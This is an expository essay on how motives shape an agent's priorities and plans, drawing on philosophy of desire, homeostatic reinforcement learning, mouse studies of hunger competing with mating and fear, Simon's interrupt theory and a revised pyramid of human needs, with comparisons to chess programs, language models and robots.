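# How an agent's motives shape its plans and priorities, in humans and in minds without human drives

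## Drives, goals, priorities and plans

A motive is whatever moves an agent to seek one outcome over another, such as hunger, love for a child or the wish to win a game. Predicting behaviour requires asking about motives, because knowledge alone does not determine what an agent will do. Two people with the same map and timetable can sensibly set off in opposite directions because they want to be in different places. In people and other animals, many of the strongest motives concern staying alive and raising offspring. These motives affect what the animal attends to first, how far ahead it looks and when it stops. An artificial system that makes plans does not need to eat or raise offspring. Its designers may have given it some other aim, or trained it in a way that leaves its aims unclear, so methods of prediction that work well for people may fail.

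Biologists, philosophers and computer scientists each have their own vocabulary for this subject. Philosophers often write "desire" where other people would say "motive". PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* explains that "desire" can mean any mental state that motivates, which would cover a sense of duty as well as a craving. From here on, "motive" has that broad sense.

### The basic terms

An agent is a system that chooses actions based on the results it expects. Someone who takes an umbrella because the sky looks dark is an agent, but a plant that bends towards a window is not, because a chemical reaction turns it without any expectation. Waser's *Evaluating Human Drives and Needs for a Safe Motivational System* draws this contrast between reflexes and goals. Philosophers disagree about what counts as an agent. The standard view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*,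 is that an agent acts intentionally and for reasons. Critics reply that this is too demanding, because some simple organisms seem to act without representing anything.

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. Catching the 8:15 is usually instrumental, since it gets a commuter to work, which earns the money for a daughter's piano lessons. If someone keeps asking why the commuter wants each of these things, the answers eventually run out. Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) lists survival, food, comfort, procreation and the absence of pain among the answers that normally end the questioning, since nobody needs a further reason to want to be comfortable. A goal can also be both final and instrumental. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), a father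 wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

Some authors write "intrinsic" instead of "final". Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, discuss a reason to keep the words apart: "intrinsic" suggests that a thing's value depends on its internal properties, but people may treasure a grandmother's ring for its own sake because it was hers.

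A drive is a standing source of motivation that pushes behaviour in one direction. Hunger, for example, comes back every day and, like many bodily drives, works to restore something to a particular level. A drive may be simpler than a desire. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has argued that drives sometimes explain an animal's behaviour just as well as desires do, without assuming that the animal represents what it is after. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) also use the word for tendencies such as self-protection in advanced machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objects in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that "drive" suggests a felt tug that willpower might resist, whereas an instrumental goal need not feel like anything. Most adults have good reason to file a tax return, for example, but few feel a drive to do it.

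In machine learning, reward is the number a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. A robot vacuum cleaner in training might get one point for each patch of dirt it picks up, and whatever it did just before getting the point becomes more likely next time. This procedure doesn't require the finished vacuum cleaner to want points. Timothy Schroeder, however, holds that to desire something just is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an odd consequence of this theory, which is that a creature that could neither move nor feel might still have desires. A more common view among philosophers ties desire to a disposition to act.

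Fitness is how well a trait or pattern is passed on by a selection process. A burr that hooks onto a passing dog spreads further than a smooth one and so has higher fitness, even though burrs don't want anything. Animals do want things, but what they want is distinct from what made their ancestors successful.

A priority is the rank a goal takes when the agent cannot serve all its goals at once. A parent whose child has a fever, for example, lets email wait. Philosophers usually test the strength of desires in a similar way. The stronger of two desires is the one the agent would act on, other things equal, if it believed it could satisfy either but not both. That test can mislead, because a tired or gloomy parent may do less for a child on a given evening without caring any less. Burdman (2025) argues that desires can be strong or weak along several dimensions, so a single number for how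 much an agent wants something may be a simplification even for people.

A plan is a set of steps that an agent settles on in advance. Many philosophers, following Michael Bratman, think that the intentions behind a plan are more than a combination of beliefs and desires. Friedman and Duede (2026) write in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that, on Bratman's account, an intention can concern distant outcomes, has to cohere with the agent's other intentions, and ends deliberation and resists reopening it. For example, someone who has booked a train for Friday morning packs on Thursday night, turns down a Friday lunch, and doesn't keep reconsidering whether to go.

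### Five features of motivational structure

Agents differ in what they want and also in how their motives are structured. Two stamp collectors may both want stamps, but one wants a complete set of a single issue and will stop on getting it, while the other wants as many stamps as possible and will never have a reason to stop. Knowing only that both want stamps is therefore little help in predicting how either will spend the next ten years.

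Five features make such differences easier to see: which motives an agent has, whether each can be satisfied, how they combine, how far ahead they reach, and whose outcomes they concern. This list is a tool for comparison, not an established theory of motivation. It combines distinctions that philosophers have drawn for separate purposes, and it is a little untidy because the first feature partly concerns the content of the motives.

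A person has many final goals, but Bostrom imagines an artificial agent with only one, to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Lacking a motive also differs from having a weak one, because even a weak motive can determine what an agent does when nothing stronger is at stake.

Goals also differ in whether they can be completed, as Bostrom's imaginary agents show. An agent that counts the grains of sand on Boracay can finish, because the number of grains is finite. One that calculates the decimal places of pi has no last digit to reach, and one that maximises the number of paperclips never has enough of them. Hunger falls somewhere in between, because a meal satisfies it for a few hours.

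An agent with several motives needs some way to combine them. The textbook method is a weighted sum. The agent scores each option *a* by how well it serves each motive *i*, written *u*ᵢ(*a*), multiplies each score by a weight *w*ᵢ for that motive's importance, and chooses the option with the largest total Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*a*). A large enough gain on one motive can then make up for a loss on another. A strict ranking doesn't allow such trade-offs. The agent compares options on its top motive alone and considers the next motive only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

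In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell, following Aristotle, argues that danger is "silenced" for a brave person who stands firm. The person knows about the danger, and in other circumstances would treat it as a good reason to leave, but here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. McDowell wanted to explain how virtue differs from mere self-control. If the brave person did weigh the danger, it would be hard to see why it would not also pull on the person, who would then have to overcome it.

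*Virtuous Construal* (Vigani, 2019) gives the example of seeing a man ahead drop a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. Someone who weighs motives against each other may return it because honesty matters more to them than a hundred dollars, but might keep ten thousand. Someone who strictly ranks honesty above money returns any sum but can still count the lost money as a cost. For the person McDowell has in mind, the chance to keep the money plays no part in the decision.

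Many philosophers find silencing hard to believe of human beings, and Simon Blackburn thinks it describes a god. Jeffrey Seidman's counterexample is a shopkeeper who can save the family business only by dishonesty and lets it go. Surely the shopkeeper has still lost something, even if cheating would have been the greater loss. Vigani answers that silencing applies only where virtue clearly requires something, and that the shopkeeper can admit that life will be worse in one respect without seeing that as a reason to cheat. She also suggests that people who are not especially virtuous may experience silencing too. Sinhababu (2016), in *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, accepts much of the phenomenon but replaces McDowell's explanation with the idea that desire directs attention, so moral reasons stand out to a good person as food does to a hungry one. We can compare agents without settling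 this dispute, as long as we allow that a motive that usually counts may have no influence in certain situations, as if its weight *w*ᵢ fell to zero there and recovered afterwards.

Motives also differ in how far ahead they reach. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Nora wants tea. She most likely wants a cup soon, and a guarantee of tea someday would not satisfy her. A motive can also exclude particular days. Bostrom borrows a character from Derek Parfit who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Such a person could still be very good at making plans, which would put all the suffering on Tuesdays.

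Finally, motives differ in whose outcomes they concern. Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, separates the object of a desire from its "target", the one for whose sake the agent has it. A parent can want a child to win an award for the child's sake or for the parent's own. Either kind of parent will pay for the lessons, but they may respond differently if the child asks to give up.

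### One free hour

Suppose a hungry traveller, a parent and a chess program each have a free hour and the use of a phone. Each can order a hot meal, call the parent's ten-year-old or analyse an unfinished chess game, but has time for only one. All three know that the kitchen is about to close, that the child is nervous about an exam in the morning and would be glad of a call, and that the program's side has a winning position in the chess game.

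| | Hungry traveller | Parent | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motives | Hunger; a liking for chess; some kindness | The child's welfare; hunger; a slight interest in chess | Winning the game |
| Can they be satisfied? | Hunger can, for a few hours | Hunger can; concern for the child has no end point | Yes, by checkmate |
| Combination | Weighted sum | Strict ranking, child first | Only one final goal |
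| Reach | This evening | Years | The end of the game |
| Whose outcomes | Mostly the traveller's | The child's, then the parent's | Those of the side it plays |
| Ranking | Meal, chess, call | Call, meal, chess | Chess; meal and call tie for last |

Small changes to the facts affect the traveller, the parent and the program differently. Being given a large sandwich would move chess to the top of the traveller's list, but it wouldn't change the priority of the parent's call. If all three receive news that the child is crying, the parent rings sooner and the traveller may reconsider, but the program doesn't change its ranking because it has no motive to which the news is relevant.

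The program had no concern for the child, so it would be wrong to say it silenced one. An observer who watched only this hour could not tell this from the program's choice, because an agent can act the same way whether a motive is missing, outranked or silenced.

### Motive as mechanism and motive as prediction

"The chess program wants to win" can be a claim about machinery inside the program or a compact way to predict its moves. The classic statement of the predictive reading is Dennett's *Intentional Systems* (1971), which describes three ways an opponent can anticipate a chess computer's next move. The opponent can work from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, which is possible in principle but hopeless in practice. The opponent can also work from its design, by following the program's instructions, or assume that it has certain goals and information and will do whatever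 is most rational given both. Dennett called the third strategy the intentional stance, and even in 1971 it was the only one an opponent could manage against the best chess computers. The prediction doesn't depend on whether the machine "really" has desires. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about current chatbots, that adopting the stance assumes nothing about a system's real nature.

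Realists want more than this. They think having a given belief or desire is like having a virus, an internal fact about which outsiders can only make good guesses. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent. For them, a creature has a desire when enough of its behaviour makes sense on that reading. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss how a language model might have intentions on such a view without a particular inner state to match each one. Dennett claimed a share of both positions, but his strategy also works on thermostats, so his view counts them as having beliefs and desires too. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter rule, that we should attribute goals only when doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. This rule allows us to attribute a goal to a mouse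 that runs, climbs, gnaws and waits to reach the same cheese, but not to a thermostat, which does only one thing that we can explain by describing its switch.

Animal behaviour is usually easy to interpret because an animal's goals are easy to guess. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses. Once an observer knows what a dog wants, the dog's actions show what it believes. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text, is harder to interpret because both its goals and its beliefs are uncertain, and many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour.

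A language model can reach its goal reliably and still make detours that don't serve it. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run, so getting the key looked like an instrumental goal. The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. Assuming that the model was trying to reach the goal square predicts nearly all of this behaviour, but not the detours. The researchers conjecture that training had left an association between keys and progress in games, which the instructions did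 not fully suppress.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, known as probes, to reconstruct the model's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one, so many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of interest in the goal. Another probe, using activity from before the model began its written reasoning, recovered the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases, against about 0.1% for random guesses, which is weak evidence of a plan. When the researchers altered the internal activity to test whether it caused the moves, simple changes at a single layer had no effect, so it remains unclear whether the information the probes recovered drives the model's behaviour.

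*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that safety work needs to know an AI system's goals and its model of the world, and recommends interpreting its mechanisms and behaviour in those terms. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes are enough for this. A person may accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a builder might assume a beam is weak just to be safe. They argue that a probe that finds a claim inside a model cannot show whether the model believes it or only accepts it, and that finding out requires varying the stakes and the setting and observing what changes. This seems right as far as it goes, and it applies to motives too, but the grid experiment shows that relying on behaviour alone is also risky, because an agent with a poor map can look as if it lacks the goal.

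The predictive reading of a motive is enough for predicting a chess opponent. It becomes risky in circumstances unlike those where it has worked, because two different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour in every case so far and different behaviour in the next. Where this matters, later sections make clear whether a motive is a claim about mechanism or a summary of behaviour.

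## How a bodily need reorders an animal's priorities

Hunger is a convenient motive to begin with because experimenters can create it by withholding food, end it by providing food, and, in mice, switch much of it on with light. It also has a natural stopping point. Homeostasis is the process of keeping temperature, blood sugar, water content and similar quantities within the narrow ranges an animal's body needs to work. A set point is the level of such a quantity that a drive acts to restore. An animal far below a set point has different priorities than it does an hour after a meal, even though its knowledge and motives are the same.

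### Drive as distance from a set point

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that food, water and warmth are rewarding because they reduce a drive. This was the leading theory of motivation for about two decades, but it could not easily explain why animals prepare for a need before they have it, or why things such as money are rewarding when they don't directly relieve a bodily need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) reformulates the theory mathematically and combines it with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward.

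Suppose the body regulates several quantities. Write hᵢ for the current level of each and hᵢ\* for its set point. The animal's drive D measures how far its body is from all the set points together:

D = (Σ |hᵢ\* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome is the fall in D that it causes, so anything that pushes the body further from its set points has a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin require n > m > 1. Because n is greater than m, drive grows faster than the deficit, and the same mouthful is worth more to a hungrier animal. Because m is greater than 1, a strong need lowers the reward for meeting other needs, so severe thirst makes eating less rewarding.

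Take n = 4 and m = 2, and an animal that is 6 units short of food and 2 units short of water. Its drive is √(6⁴ + 2⁴), or about 36.2. One unit of food would bring that down to √(5⁴ + 2⁴), or 25.3, which is a reward of 10.9. One unit of water would bring it down only to √(6⁴ + 1⁴), or 36.0, a reward of 0.2. If the animal takes the better option each time, its choices run like this:

| Food short by | Water short by | Reward for a unit of food | Reward for a unit of water | Choice |
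|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 10.9 | 0.2 | Eat |
| 5 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.3 | Eat |
| 4 | 2 | 6.6 | 0.5 | Eat |
| 3 | 2 | 4.2 | 0.8 | Eat |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either (say it eats) |
| 1 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.7 | Drink |

The water deficit is the same in every row, yet the reward for drinking rises from 0.2 to 2.7 as the hunger goes away. Once both deficits are gone, another unit of food or water would have a reward of −1, so the animal stops eating and drinking.

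This is close to the weighted sum described earlier, but the weights depend on the state of the body. For very small portions, the ratio between the two weights is the cube of the ratio between the deficits, so a deficit three times as large gets 27 times the weight. An animal with one severe need therefore behaves almost as if it ranked that need strictly first, but it trades its needs off against each other when they are nearly equal.

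The formula also makes the animal cautious. If an animal is 6 units short of food and not thirsty, getting 3 units for certain brings a reward of 27, while a coin toss between 6 units and nothing brings 18 on average. A portion can also be too large. Eating 12 units would bring no reward, because it would leave the animal as far above its set point as it had been below.

An agent that gets 11 points for every unit of food and 3 for every unit of water, however much it has had, also eats first, and its first four choices match the animal's. But it then keeps eating for as long as there is food, never turns to the water, and is indifferent between the coin toss and the certain portion. The two agents behave differently because of how their rewards change with supply, which doesn't depend on whether they are alive. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement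 learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024), a simulated four-legged robot rewarded for reducing its drive learned to walk around and balance its intake of two nutrients.

### Why relief has to come soon

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal seeking these rewards will also keep its body stable, on the condition that it discounts the future. Let γ be the share of its value that a payoff keeps for each step of delay, so that γ = 0.9 means a discount rate of 10% per step. The animal's successive rewards are D₀ − D₁, then γ(D₁ − D₂), then γ²(D₂ − D₃), and so on. Every drive level after D₀ appears twice in this sum, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra factor of γ. Collecting the terms gives

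total discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change D₀, which is where it starts. The last bracket is the discounted total of its later deviations from the set points. As long as γ is less than 1, then, whichever course of action brings the most reward also brings the least deviation. (The proof compares courses that all end at the set point.)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes, so the route no longer affects the total reward. Suppose the animal that is 6 units short of food, and not thirsty, can eat its fill now or wait until it is 8 units short. Eating now brings a reward of 36. Waiting brings a reward of −28, and eating then brings 64, so the total is also 36, even though the animal has spent the time in a worse condition. With γ = 0.9, the total for waiting falls to 29.6, and the animal eats now.

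Keramati and Gutkin offer this as an explanation of why animals discount at all, but it seems to apply more narrowly. Discounting is necessary in their model because reward is a change in drive, so a later gain can cancel any earlier loss. An agent penalized at every moment it was away from its set points would have a reason to hurry back even without discounting. The proof also concerns ideal behaviour, and in Keramati and Gutkin's own simulations, even learners that did not discount avoided extreme states.

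The same reasoning explains preparation, which Hull's theory could not. Keramati and Gutkin model a 1980 experiment in which rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop was large on the first day but had disappeared after eight days. On the ninth day the rats got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. In the model, warming up early is worthwhile because it reduces the total deviation to come. So a need can direct behaviour even when there is no deficit, as when a well-fed person shops for the week.

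Animals also have to judge food before they have digested it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals use taste and smell to estimate how much the food will reduce the drive. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water if it was delivered to the mouth, but not if it went through a tube into the stomach. When animals got water by both routes, however, the total amount determined when they stopped drinking. On this account, animals learn from the estimate but stop drinking based on the body's actual state.

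An animal's estimate of what a food will supply can be wrong. Animals will work for saccharin, for example, which tastes like food but supplies no energy. Keramati and Gutkin represent very tasty food by adding a fixed bonus to the reward for each mouthful. With the numbers used above, a bonus of 4 per unit makes the animal keep eating until it is 2 units over its set point, so it behaves exactly like an animal with a higher set point.

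That coincidence bears on a dispute about whether set points exist. Some biologists think that body weight, for instance, settles where opposing influences balance, with no stored target. Keramati and Gutkin answer that any such balance can be rewritten mathematically as a drive with a set point. This is a good defence of the set point as a summary of behaviour, but it doesn't show that the brain stores a target. Someone predicting how an animal will respond to a change in its food supply may need to know whether the brain does.

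### What hungry mice give up

AgRP neurons, a small group of cells in the hypothalamus at the base of the brain, become active when a mouse is short of energy. Activating them artificially makes a well-fed mouse eat. Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019), in *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, used these neurons to study how hunger competes with mating and fighting. They tested male mice in their home cages in five states: well fed, 18 hours without food, 48 hours without food, and well fed with light activating the AgRP neurons either during the trial or for 20 minutes beforehand. In each 20-minute trial, the mouse had food, a sexually receptive female, or both. Each group had 16 mice.

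When there was food in the cage, hungrier males spent less time pursuing and mounting the female. They spent the least time on this when the light stayed on throughout the trial. When there was no food, males in all five hunger states spent similar amounts of time on mating. Males also ate less when a female was present, however hungry they were, and ate more than usual after she had gone.

The result was less symmetrical for fighting. When the intruder was a smaller male, residents that had fasted for 48 hours or were under continuous stimulation fought least when food was available, but the intruder hardly changed how much they ate. Burnett and colleagues point out that fights are shorter than courtships, so a resident may have had time to fight and eat.

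Danger could outweigh even severe hunger. Male intruders (12 to 16 per group) ate readily at home but very little in another male's empty cage. When the owner was present, only one intruder ate as many as five small pellets. Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*, link this kind of suppression to another group of hypothalamic cells. When fasted mice faced a threat they had learned to recognise, activating these cells reduced feeding.

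Keramati and Gutkin illustrate competition between needs by remarking that nobody plays chess or looks for sex on an empty stomach. Burnett's hungry male mice did look for sex when there was no food available. Keramati and Gutkin's model can partly explain this, because an option with a lowered reward may still be the best one available. But if hunger had made mating much less rewarding, the starved males should have been less keen to mate even without food, and they weren't. This result doesn't test the model cleanly, because the model has no set point for sex and Keramati and Gutkin leave social rewards as an open problem. That problem is larger for human social motives.

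Recordings of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in learning about and working for rewards, give the model mixed support. In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) found that activating AgRP neurons raised the dopamine response to food and lowered the response to cocaine, the sort of suppression the model predicts. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues (2025) trained 11 mice to respond to one tone for food and another for water. After a night without food, the mice completed 68% of the food trials and 29% of the water trials, and a night without water reversed the pattern. But activating AgRP neurons strengthened the dopamine response to the food tone without changing the response to the water tone. This lack of suppression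 is awkward for the model, because food and water are the case it should handle best.

### Need and motivation

Burnett's result may make sense if we separate needing food from being motivated to get it. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, define need as the deficit the animal expects, meaning its present deficit adjusted for the changes it foresees. Motivation builds up from need over time while also leaking away, and the animal acts when motivation crosses a threshold. Motivation starts to build only when the animal can get at the food.

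Kim and colleagues recorded from AgRP neurons and lateral hypothalamic LepR neurons in groups of four to six mice. When hungry mice set off towards a snack or touched it, AgRP activity fell and LepR activity rose. When the experimenter shut a door between the mice and the food, AgRP activity rose again and LepR activity stayed level. When the mice gave up on a food tray that was too high to reach, AgRP activity rose and LepR activity fell. These results are consistent with AgRP neurons tracking need and LepR neurons tracking motivation.

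Stimulating the neurons gave stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues used light to activate either LepR or AgRP neurons for ten seconds in well-fed mice. With LepR neurons, the mice stopped eating as soon as the light went off. With AgRP neurons, they kept eating for a while, as expected if the need had built up motivation that took time to fade. However, the samples were small, and in the simpler tests a model in which LepR neurons track need inversely fitted about as well as the motivation model; only a longer sequence of events distinguished the two.

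Results from artificial stimulation also need careful interpretation. AgRP neurons normally become less active when a mouse finds food, so using light to keep them active creates a hunger that food cannot relieve. This may be why Burnett's continuously stimulated mice neglected the female even more than mice that had gone two days without eating.

The distinction may help with another problem in the worked example, where the animal alternates between food and water once the two deficits are equal. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (Richman, Ticea et al., 2023) reports 22 sessions in which 15 hungry and thirsty mice chose between a food spout and a water spout that were equally close. The mice stayed with one reward for a long run, then switched suddenly at unpredictable moments, rather than alternating. When their needs were roughly balanced, they repeated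 their last choice more than 90% of the time. Their last choice predicted the next one better than their needs did, although greater thirst did make water more likely overall.

Richman and colleagues explain this by picturing a ball that moves randomly in a landscape with a valley for each need. A stronger need makes a deeper valley, and the random motion occasionally carries the ball from one valley to another. Kim and colleagues suggest that built-up motivation takes time to decay, which would also keep an animal at one task. On either account, someone who knew an animal's needs exactly could still predict only the odds of its next choice.

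### Interrupts and attention

The animal in the worked example compares food with water after every mouthful, and the comparison takes no time or effort. A real mind can't review all its goals at every moment and still get anything done. According to *Balancing acts*, a 2026 review, how brains choose between feeding, safety and company is still poorly understood, but Herbert Simon made an argument in 1967 about what any such system would have to do. His paper, *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, answered the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had complained that computer programs pursue a single goal while human thought serves many motives at once.

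Simon assumed that people can attend to only a few things at a time. They can still pursue many goals by queuing them. A person works on one goal until it is finished, the result is good enough, or time or ideas run out, and then turns to the next. This works if the goals together need only a small part of the available time and each enters the queue early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start well before starvation, by a margin that depends on how much energy the body stores and how long it usually takes to find food.

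Some things can't wait in a queue, so Simon concluded that the mind also needs an interrupt system, which monitors almost continuously for urgent conditions and sets the current activity aside when one arises. For bodily needs, he described a drive that grows with the hours of deprivation and interrupts when it passes a threshold. The drive grows faster when the body's reserve is smaller. Sudden noises and worrying memories can also interrupt. Simon thought that much of what we call emotion is this mechanism operating, and Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later developed a related theory. In Simon's account, the interruption comes first and causes the racing heart and the feelings, so an agent could have interrupts without feeling anything.

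Interrupts can do harm if they keep coming, because they prevent the agent from dealing with whatever set them off. Practice makes them rarer. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, whereas an experienced one has learned to talk and balance at the same time.

The part of Simon's argument that rests on human limits would not apply to a machine with much more attention. A machine that could watch its battery, its surroundings and all its goals without slowing its main task would never miss an emergency because it was busy. If it were also very fast, it might work in steps so short that it could always finish the current one before responding. Simon allowed that a single processor could keep continuous watch by switching rapidly between jobs.

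More attention would not give a robot more arms, though, or let it spend the same money twice. If a child runs in front of a robot carrying a tray, the robot has to stop, however many other things it can think about. Simon also argued that when the parts of a parallel system depend on one another, something has to coordinate them, and that the coordinator must work serially. His argument has less force for tasks that don't interact, which a large enough machine could run side by side. But any machine that acts in a changing world needs some way to drop a plan halfway through, even if it has only one final goal, because a flat battery would stop it from pursuing that goal too.

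A robot's threshold for seeking energy could be very different from ours. The timing of human hunger reflects how much energy a body stores and how long food takes to find. When a robot needs to recharge would depend on its battery and the distance to the nearest socket, so expecting it to stop work every few hours, as a hungry person does, could be badly wrong.

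## How reproduction shapes human priorities

A person can live to ninety without ever having sex or children, but will die within days without water. Courtship and parenthood therefore differ somewhat from eating and drinking, which correct deficits that would otherwise be fatal. The wish to raise a child can also affect what someone does for decades, whereas a meal changes an animal's priorities for only a few hours.

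### Rebuilding Maslow's pyramid

In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed that human needs form a hierarchy, which textbooks usually draw as a pyramid. Bodily needs are at the bottom, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem and finally self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's own potential, as a musician does by making music. Maslow thought people turn to a higher need once they have satisfied the lower ones. He put sexual desire at the bottom with hunger, and gave raising children no level of its own.

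*Renovating the Pyramid of Needs* (Kenrick, Griskevicius and colleagues, 2010) keeps the idea of a hierarchy but separates three questions that Maslow tended to combine: how a motive helped our ancestors to reproduce, when in life it appears, and what triggers it at a given moment. A mother nurses her baby because nursing kept her ancestors' infants alive, because pregnancy changed her hormones, and because the baby has just begun to suck. All three explanations are true, but she needn't have the first in mind. Birds likewise migrate when the days get shorter, probably without knowing that this will bring them to better food.

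Kenrick and colleagues redraw the upper part of Maslow's pyramid by asking how each motive helped reproduction. They remove self-actualisation and add three reproductive motives: finding a mate, keeping a mate and parenting. They also divide up what Maslow called love, because different kinds of love follow different rules. Parents expect to give a child far more than they get back, but the same imbalance could end a friendship.

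The order of the levels comes from life-history theory, a branch of biology that studies how organisms divide limited energy between growing, surviving and reproducing. One species of tenrec, a small mammal from Madagascar, is sexually mature 40 days after birth. An elephant takes about a hundred times as long. Humans also mature slowly, and spend the time learning skills and making friends as well as growing. A baby wants food and warmth. Friendship starts to matter later in childhood, and reputation matters only once there are people to impress. Interest in finding a mate follows puberty, and the motives to keep a mate and look after children normally come later.

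Parenting is therefore at the top because it comes last, not because it matters most. In Pacific Standard's article *Maslow's Pyramid Gets a Makeover*, Kenrick said the group could equally have put grandparenting there. The psychologist Joshua Ackerman, who broadly agrees with Kenrick, wondered in the same article whether a pyramid was the right shape, since it suggests progress towards something better.

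Later motives don't replace earlier ones. A salmon puts all its energy into one burst of breeding and then dies, so reproduction really does take over from survival. Human parents have to stay alive to bring up their children, and they go on needing food, safety and friends. Kenrick and colleagues draw the levels as overlapping triangles to show that an adult has all of these motives available at once. Which of them is active depends largely on the threats and opportunities that the person notices. Kenrick and colleagues give examples for each:

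| Motive, in order of appearance | An opportunity that can activate it | A threat that can activate it |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily needs | The smell of cooking | Lack of food or water |
| Self-protection | Familiar people nearby | An angry stranger; darkness |
| Affiliation | Someone who has returned favours | Someone who cheats |
| Status | Signs of respect | Signs of disrespect |
| Finding a mate | An attractive person who flirts | An attractive rival |
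| Keeping a mate | A partner's expressions of love | A partner who flirts with someone else |
| Parenting | A child's smile | A child's distress |

Suppose someone is having lunch with their boss and finds a scorpion on their leg. Getting rid of it will come before both the food and the conversation. If it is only an ant, and the boss has just mentioned a promotion, they can deal with it later. In the weighted sum, a cue temporarily raises the weight of one motive, by an amount that depends on what is at stake and on the person. Someone who generally feels unsafe should respond more strongly to a dark street than someone who doesn't, and a crying baby affects a parent more than it affects a teenager.

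This is a useful list of what to look for, but it doesn't include how much weight each item carries. If a child starts crying just as the boss brings up the promotion, we can't use the pyramid to predict what the parent will do. Kenrick and colleagues say it is still an open question which triggers override which, and they describe much of their proposal as speculation.

### The argument over self-actualisation

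Kenrick and colleagues offer two explanations of why people strive to fulfil their potential. This striving may be a side effect of other abilities, such as setting goals and imagining possible selves, with no function of its own. Or it may have helped our ancestors in the same way as pursuing status did, since gifted artists such as Pablo Picasso and Duke Ellington often win fame, money and lovers. Kenrick and colleagues don't think that a pianist practises with these rewards in mind.

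In *What Happened to Self-Actualization?* (2010), Peterson and Park welcome the evolutionary approach but think it premature to reduce self-actualisation to status and reproduction. They conclude from their reading about highly creative people that such people do the work for its own sake and think of nothing else while doing it. In *A Theory of Human Needs Should Be Human-Centered, Not Animal-Centered* (2010), Kesebir, Graham and Oishi make the broader objection that the new pyramid leaves out what is distinctive about people, above all how culture shapes what they want.

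Schaller, Neuberg and colleagues (2010), in *Pyramid Power*, reply that a motive belongs in the pyramid only if it was clearly linked to reproduction over a long stretch of human evolution and is present in people everywhere. They think self-actualisation fails both tests and that nobody has defined it clearly. It may appeal mainly to people in individualistic Western societies. On culture, they agree that people have countless goals that no chimpanzee has, such as marrying a neurosurgeon, but argue that these goals serve a small set of older needs.

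Much of this disagreement disappears once we separate what a person wants from why humans evolved to want it. Painting can be a painter's final goal even if the capacity to care about painting spread because it brought status. But Kenrick and colleagues also claim that the pursuits of art and status are "rooted in a common motivational system". If they are right, artists who were certain that nobody would ever see their work should lose some interest in it. The evolutionary argument doesn't establish that the two pursuits share a system, because natural selection could also have produced a separate motive to make art that happened to bring status.

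ASU News' *Is a biological driver behind our need for self-fulfillment?* (2017) describes research by Krems, Kenrick and Neel. In one of their studies, 565 people said what they would be doing right now if they were realising their full potential, then rated how far their answer reflected each of the evolutionary motives. Status received the highest ratings. This shows that people associate self-actualisation with status, but not that the researchers' list of motives is complete, because participants rated only the motives on that list. When predicting what a particular composer will do with a free afternoon, it seems safer to keep self-actualisation as a possible motive, whatever its evolutionary origin.

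### What people say they put first

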